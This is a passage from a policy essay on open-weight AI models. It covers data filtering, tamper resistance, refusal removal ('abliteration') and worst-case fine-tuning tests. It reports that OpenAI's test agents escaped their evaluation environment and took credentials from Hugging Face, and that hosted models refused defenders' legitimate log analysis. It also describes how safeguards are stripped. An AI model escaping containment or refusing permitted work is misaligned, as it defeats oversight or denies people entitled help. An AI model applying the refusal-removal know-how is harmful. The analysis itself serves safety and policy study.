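A subject can also be too narrow to filter well. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that removing niche scientific topics gave less durable protection than removing whole fields, perhaps because a model can infer part of a missing topic from related ones. The best subject to filter is therefore one that is rare in the training data, distinct from what the supplier wants to keep, and dependent on precise facts. Parts of biology fit this description better than computer security does.

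### Larger models and finer filters

Two research teams tested in 2026 whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They removed individual tokens as well as whole documents because a model can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, had learned some French, for example, from scattered phrases in English documents.

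They measured the effect by how little computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, it would need about one thirtieth as much as the filtered model used with document filtering, and less than one seven-thousandth with token filtering. The gap grew with model size. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss elsewhere, and learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model did.

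That last result counters the objection to filtering that a model must understand a danger in order to refuse it. The factor of 7,000 measures how much the filter slowed learning during the original training, not how much harder it is for a holder to undo the filter. Against fine-tuning, the filter was about ten times as robust as a leading method of removing knowledge after training.

Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict the structure and behaviour of proteins. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights. As model size increased, the filtered models' predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models' predictions did. For other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

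Undoing the filter also cost more for larger models, because they had more to relearn. Even so, restoring the largest model's lost performance took at most 20 GPU hours, or under $80. By a rough estimate, that is less than half a percent of the computing used to train it. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so a shortage of data gives little protection here, though a shortage of text might protect a chatbot. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, and their tests measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

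Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by repeatedly adjusting the model during its original training to make it worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a billion-weight model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as one whose training data had only been filtered. If the same factor applied to the $50 run against *Deep Ignorance*, the price would be about $1,000. That would put off some holders, but it is still less than Anthropic spent on removing GLM-5.3's refusals. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn, though this trade-off improved with model size.

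None of these experiments used a model close to the size of GLM-5.3. There is some discouraging evidence from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is much larger than the models they used. OpenAI filtered its training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology collections. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared it with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model without the same reduction. The two models scored about equally on general tests, and gpt-oss-120b was no worse at biology than those scores would predict. However, halving a collection is much weaker than removing it, since a fact that appeared in 1,000 documents would still appear in about 500.

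### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous it could become if someone else modified it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its abilities. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to make one version as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

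They compared these versions with o3, a stronger hosted model from OpenAI, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The comparison with o3 was therefore a rough check on absolute danger, and the comparison with the open-weight models showed what a release would add to what anyone could already download.

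On a test requiring written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered version scored above the human experts' 20%, but it was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On those, the altered model was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model. Wallace and colleagues had not given the other open-weight models the same extra training, so the comparison with them probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add.

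The hacking results were less worrying. The extra training made no statistically significant difference on puzzles from professional-level competitions, and o3 did at least as well as every version of gpt-oss on every test. In simulated computer networks, all the models failed completely unless they received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused in these tests, so removing its refusals could not have raised its scores.

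Most failures occurred because the model misjudged how long commands would take, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches, mistakes that had little to do with computer security. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching published code in private, but not on a live system without being noticed.

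### The outside review and the decision

OpenAI asked outside groups to review its methods. One of them, METR (2025), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of those.

The sixth was to state clearly which results would put a model in the "High" category. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or explain its reasoning. Outsiders can therefore examine how the tests worked but cannot tell what result would have stopped the release.

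The review was also narrow. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and could recommend only what OpenAI could do within 14 business days. It did not judge whether releasing the weights was wise. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider actors richer than the imagined attacker, such as a biology company that retrained the model heavily and then shared the result. METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

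OpenAI released the model, partly because of these results. Wallace and colleagues concluded that it might slightly increase what people could do in biology with open-weight models but would not advance the frontier much. They also warned against judging each release only by comparison with the previous one. If ten successive models were each 5% more capable than the one before, no single step would look alarming, but the tenth would be 63% more capable than the model before the first.

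### How such a test ages

The test shows what people could do with the gpt-oss weights in 2025, but the weights will stay in circulation for years. Better software for running a model as an agent might fix some of the failures in the hacking tests, and Wallace and colleagues list the simplicity of their own software as a limitation. New training methods could also get more out of the same weights. Tse and colleagues accept that a comparison at the time of release does not settle how much harm a model could later cause.

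The generous assumptions about the attacker partly address this problem. If the cost of the computing behind such an attack halved every year, work that cost $1 million in 2025 would cost $125,000 in 2028. Many more people could then afford it, but the test would already have shown roughly what they could achieve. The test would not show what attackers could achieve with a new method that made the model more capable than OpenAI managed to make it.

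Newer models have also overtaken gpt-oss. By late 2026, someone looking for a downloadable model to help with hacking had little reason to choose it over GLM-5.3. The release of gpt-oss therefore matters less than it did, but only because a more dangerous model is available.

Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever a model's training, tools, agent abilities or form of release changes materially. The developer will know about those changes, but someone else may find a better way to use an old model without the developer knowing. Repeating the test on a model that has already been released can still warn defenders and inform the decision about the next one.

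### What developers report

Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from different organisations, released between January and October 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety: Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano, IBM's Granite 3.3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. For Qwen3 and Gemma 3, the discussion was no more than three sentences long. Some of the six described selecting data for later stages of training, where it probably gives less protection against tampering.

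Of the ten developers, only OpenAI reported testing its model after deliberate tampering, and none reported training a model to resist tampering, as TAR does. Developers may do more than they publish, and these counts don't cover the companies' 2026 models.

Filtering is better established among developers of biological models. Maiwald and colleagues call it the usual safeguard there and give two examples. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model described in *Nature* in 2026, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

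The clearest change for general-purpose models in 2026 is that one developer, Z.ai, began recommending both measures. Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety work. In November, it and Concordia AI set out a framework that describes filtering as one of the most durable defences available and treats worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning as necessary before releasing weights. The framework does not show that Z.ai did either for GLM-5.3, and the documentation for its earlier GLM-4.5 mentioned neither.

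Casper and colleagues acknowledge that suppliers have limited commercial reasons to follow such advice. Filtering is fairly cheap, but a serious worst-case test needs specialists and a lot of computing power, and its results may give the supplier a reason to withhold a finished model.

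## What followed when models without refusals circulated openly

Few suppliers have followed that advice, and removing refusals has meanwhile grown from a research topic into a hobby and a small business. Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by the time of WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 in July 2026 under several labels that uploaders use for models without safeguards.

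These upload counts don't show how many people use the models, and one person posting five versions of an altered model adds five to the total. Uploaders also choose the labels themselves, so some labeled models may still refuse many requests, while some unlabeled ones may have lost their refusals. Still, roughly tenfold growth is decent evidence that removal has become easier and more popular. The danger depends more on the most capable altered model that people can get than on the number of weaker ones.

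People want such models for various reasons. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the tool turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more. A novelist may be tired of refusals over a murder scene, and a security tester may get them during routine work. The upload counts don't show how many users are people like these and how many are criminals.

### A rule about what a model is for

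Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals may do all of these on request, even if the person who altered it intended none of them. Whether the policy prohibits such a model therefore depends on the uploader's purpose, and the model's label is often the best clue to that purpose.

In early October the company took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered other altered models and that other people were still advertising theirs for attacks. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest. If it decides mainly by how a model is advertised, an uploader can comply by giving the same weights a more neutral name.

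Alan Woodward, who had worried about foreign customers during the Fable suspension, called the collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes that from giving everyone models with the safeguards already removed. Andrew Arditi, who worked on the 2024 paper that found a single direction for refusal, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

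Woodward's distinction is the right one for judging the platform. Taking down an altered model does not affect the person who altered it, but it raises *c*, the cost of removing the safety control, for everyone who would otherwise have downloaded it.

A customer can also rent an altered model. By early September 2026 a startup was selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 that it had abliterated, according to famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). The startup markets the model for offensive security work and testing AI agents. It runs the model on its own computers and does not offer the altered weights for download.

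Renting removes the need to own hardware, which had been the main remaining obstacle to running a model of this size. But the startup, like any host, can read requests and close accounts, and the police can ask it for payment records. *p* is therefore higher for its customers than for someone who runs a private copy.

### What the refusals had been stopping

Removing a model's refusals matters only if they were stopping someone. Two tests in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) had nearly opposite results on whether they were. In one, the American centre gave the unaltered model 30 requests for help with hacking that was clearly malicious or unauthorised. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added publicly known wordings meant to get past refusals.

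In the other test, CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, with nothing openly malicious in the request. The model refused none of the ten tasks. This is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of accepting all ten. But a refusal rate anywhere near the one in the first test is very unlikely.

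CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found something similar with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely interfered.

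These refusals depend on the stated purpose of a request. An attacker who doesn't state the purpose can get much of the same help from the original model, so *b*, the extra value of a copy without refusals, is small for that kind of work. The refusals mostly stopped people who stated a harmful purpose or whose request could have no innocent reading.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June, about a week after GLM-5.2 came out, that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its limits. Their interest suggests that the refusals had been an obstacle to them, though evidently a minor one.

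Kimi K3 was less capable of carrying out attacks than the strongest American models in these tests. In a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of an attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It did not achieve the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 Chrome tasks. The strongest American models, with their suppliers' external filters switched off, achieved it in an average of 20.

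*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* treats the Kimi K3 results as a sign that open models may be less of a threat than people fear. That reading was reasonable in July but less convincing by the end of August. On Z.ai's own run of the Chrome tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

Refusals were a greater obstacle in biology than in hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, though much more often, and in more detail, than the American ones. Prompts worded to get past its refusals often made its answers less detailed. Someone seeking answers to such questions would therefore gain more than a hacker from a copy without refusals.

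In the biology test, CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The American models ran with whatever external filters their suppliers used for the public, while GLM-5.2 had only its training, so part of the gap comes from comparing hosted models with a downloadable one. The Kimi K3 assessment covered only hacking. CAISI did not test any altered models, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

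### The search for attacks

There is little public evidence that criminals have used altered open models in serious attacks. The forum posts show interest, and a ransomware analyst told Axios that attackers who used to buy purpose-built criminal models from one another could now make their own from GLM-5.2. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. The report does not identify the agents' models as altered, and an unaltered model might have been enough, since the refusals did so little to prevent such work.

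Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, said in June that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs researchers had found in use were not very good, and that few criminals had the skill to get the gains in scale they wanted.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, made the best-known argument from missing evidence. On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, he wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed. *GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético* (Blanco, 2026) summarises the position as no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. Lambert also argued that even if the weights of Claude Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with incidents rising faster than they already were but not jumping suddenly.

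Lambert's argument is persuasive because the people who wanted restrictions had predicted serious harm. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. By October, criminals could download a model close to Mythos, and no disaster had followed.

How much the silence proves depends on how often anybody could have broken it. Suppose that investigators publicly tie a given attack to GLM-5.3 with probability *a* within the period. If there were *n* attacks and each came to light independently, the chance of no public report is

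(1 − *a*)^*n*

If *a* is 10%, the chance of seeing no reports would be 35% after ten serious attacks and about 4% after thirty. A month without a report would then be good evidence against thirty attacks but weak evidence against ten. The 10% is a guess and could easily be too high, since victims often take weeks to notice a break-in and the stolen files do not show which model helped to steal them.

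Lambert also points out that most of the attacks in the public record involved closed models. We should expect this whichever kind criminals prefer, because suppliers of hosted models can read requests and publish what they find, as Anthropic did with the Russian drone developers. Nobody can write such a report about a copy of GLM-5.3 on a criminal's own machine.

The lack of reports is much stronger evidence against the worst predictions than against milder ones. If hospitals or power companies had failed across a continent, the public would have known, even if nobody could name the model. But thefts and extortion could rise moderately for a long time without anyone connecting the increase to open models. Blanco reports that Lambert admitted to having much to learn about how cybersecurity works and expected the true answer to take years.

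In late October, a run of disclosures of critical software flaws got the nickname "Black October", and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by the earlier argument but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software.

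The surge of disclosures is ambiguous evidence, though, because it could mean that defenders were finding the flaws before attackers did. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws with Claude Mythos Preview. The theft at Binance is also inconclusive, because hackers have a long history of stealing from cryptocurrency companies without help from AI models.

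An attacker also has to take several steps to turn a model's abilities into losses for victims. In Lambert's example, the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page and make money from their files. Blanco points out that Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3's safeguards did not run any code, so they measured whether the model would help, not whether an attack would have worked.

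### The defenders whom hosted models turned away

The best-documented use of an open model in a real intrusion was by the victim, Hugging Face. In July 2026 it detected an AI agent that had broken into some of its internal data and taken several credentials. The intruder turned out to be a set of OpenAI's test agents, which had escaped the environment where OpenAI was evaluating them.

Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help analyse its logs. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the commercial models it tried blocked the requests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The company switched to GLM-5.2. Because it ran the model on hardware it controlled, it also did not have to send the stolen credentials and other sensitive records to an outside supplier during the emergency.

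Another team had a similar problem with less at stake. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter in an AI newsletter, reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused the team's security requests. In one case, Fable's safeguards flagged a request to scan a program for flaws.

These cases are a good argument for letting defenders have capable models that do not refuse them, but a weaker one for removing refusals, because GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face without being modified. Its leniency, which had worried CAISI, made it useful here, though it might well have refused an overtly malicious request. SiliconANGLE also overstates the model's strength by ranking it level with Fable 5. On CAISI's Chrome tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. But reading logs is easier than breaking into a browser, and a weaker model is more useful for that work if the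 stronger one refuses to do it.

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it claimed a broader benefit for defence, saying its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. It also offered to use a model to scan the code of volunteer-run projects for bugs. A supplier could provide that service without releasing any weights, but Hugging Face needed the weights for its private use during the intrusion.

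### Two weeks and several months

If refusals do not last, a supplier can still choose when to release the weights. Holders cannot remove a delay, which is unusual among controls, because nobody outside the supplier has the weights until it ends.

When Z.ai announced its two-week delay for GLM-5.3, it admitted that it would lose control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios. Three days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable models for this work, and the requirement has no end date.

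Two weeks is a short time in which to repair the world's software. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders with a strong model can fix half of the remaining flaws it can find every 60 days. They would fix about 15% of them in two weeks, 75% in four months and 91% in seven months. The rate is assumed, and some equipment is never repaired, but the example shows why the months between closed and open models matter more than the two weeks.

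The British institute calls this gap preparation time. Its tests put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models of similar hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, which the institute treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The institute cautioned that these results could not predict whether open models would soon repeat the jump in ability that Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. GLM-5.3 came close within months. Its weights were due around 28 August, about twenty weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai's voluntary delay accounted for two of those weeks.

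Preparation time also helps only those who can prepare. For much of that time, a limited group of partners had access to Mythos Preview, and a small hospital could benefit only if a partner fixed software the hospital used and the hospital then installed the fix. Z.ai also gave its two weeks of preparation time to selected partners.

Another difficulty is that a delay withholds only the new weights, and the previous set is already public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further. This more than doubled its score on the Chrome tests within two months. Another organisation with similar skills, practice environments and computing power could have started from the same public weights. Very few have all three, which is perhaps the main reason the delay made any difference.

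### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models mainly on the provider, normally the supplier. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025. Under the code, providers of models that pose systemic risk should use safeguards that are robust enough under deliberate attacks, such as fine-tuning, and should take into account how they release the model.

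A supplier of hosted models can try to meet that standard. For open weights, no published defence would meet a strict version of it, since all 21 models in TamperBench failed. But under the code, safeguards need only be appropriate, so a supplier could argue that the model is tolerable even without refusals, as OpenAI tried to establish for gpt-oss. It would be much harder to argue that refusal training alone is an adequate safeguard for a downloadable model with dangerous abilities.

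Someone who alters a model significantly can become a provider too. As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 ask whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If the modifier cannot know or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10^25 arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for others. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

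Anthropic's removal of GLM-5.3's refusals took about 2,200 GPU hours. If each GPU sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the total was

2,200 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3.2 × 10^21 operations

That is about a thousandth of the substitute threshold for a model with systemic risk, and a tenth of the lower threshold. At $2 per GPU hour, reaching the higher threshold would cost about $4.6 million, compared with Anthropic's $4,400. A company could therefore become a provider by spending $5 million to train a model on tax law, while someone who removed every refusal from a model would remain far below the threshold.

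The Commission sensibly chose to measure computing, because it is an objective number and a low threshold would impose paperwork on thousands of people who adapt models for harmless purposes. The threshold is only indicative, so a regulator could argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing that took. That argument follows the principle better than the numerical test does, but whoever modified the model could fairly object that the guidelines had suggested otherwise.

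Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because removing refusals can take as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning. A rule could instead apply to anyone who deliberately removes a safeguard and then distributes the result. Regulators would still need to find that person. As with emissions software for trucks, a business that sells access would be easier to find than an anonymous uploader or a private holder.

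### What American rules leave out

American rules focus on developers and the period around release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release and a classified process for measuring the models' hacking abilities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

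GLM-5.3's training run was very probably below that line. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token of text, and GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its 753 billion weights at a time. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 417 trillion tokens, roughly 760 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models were trained on. A model can therefore be among the best at hacking and still fall outside a rule based on the size of its training run.

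Neither measure places specific duties on a holder who removes a model's refusals after its release, a website that hosts the altered copy, or a startup that rents it out. Laws against breaking into computers cover the break-in itself, whichever model helped, but not preparing a model that could assist with an attack.

The American government can test foreign models and publish the results, as it did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It published the Kimi K3 assessment on 23 July, a few days before the weights were due, and the GLM-5.2 assessment a month after that model's weights came out. The testing gave officials no power to stop either release, whereas they had cut off foreign users' access to a hosted American model in a day.

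In August the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, according to Axios. A federal rule could reach American platforms and companies that sell access to altered models, but it would have much less effect on a supplier in Beijing or on anyone who had already saved a copy.
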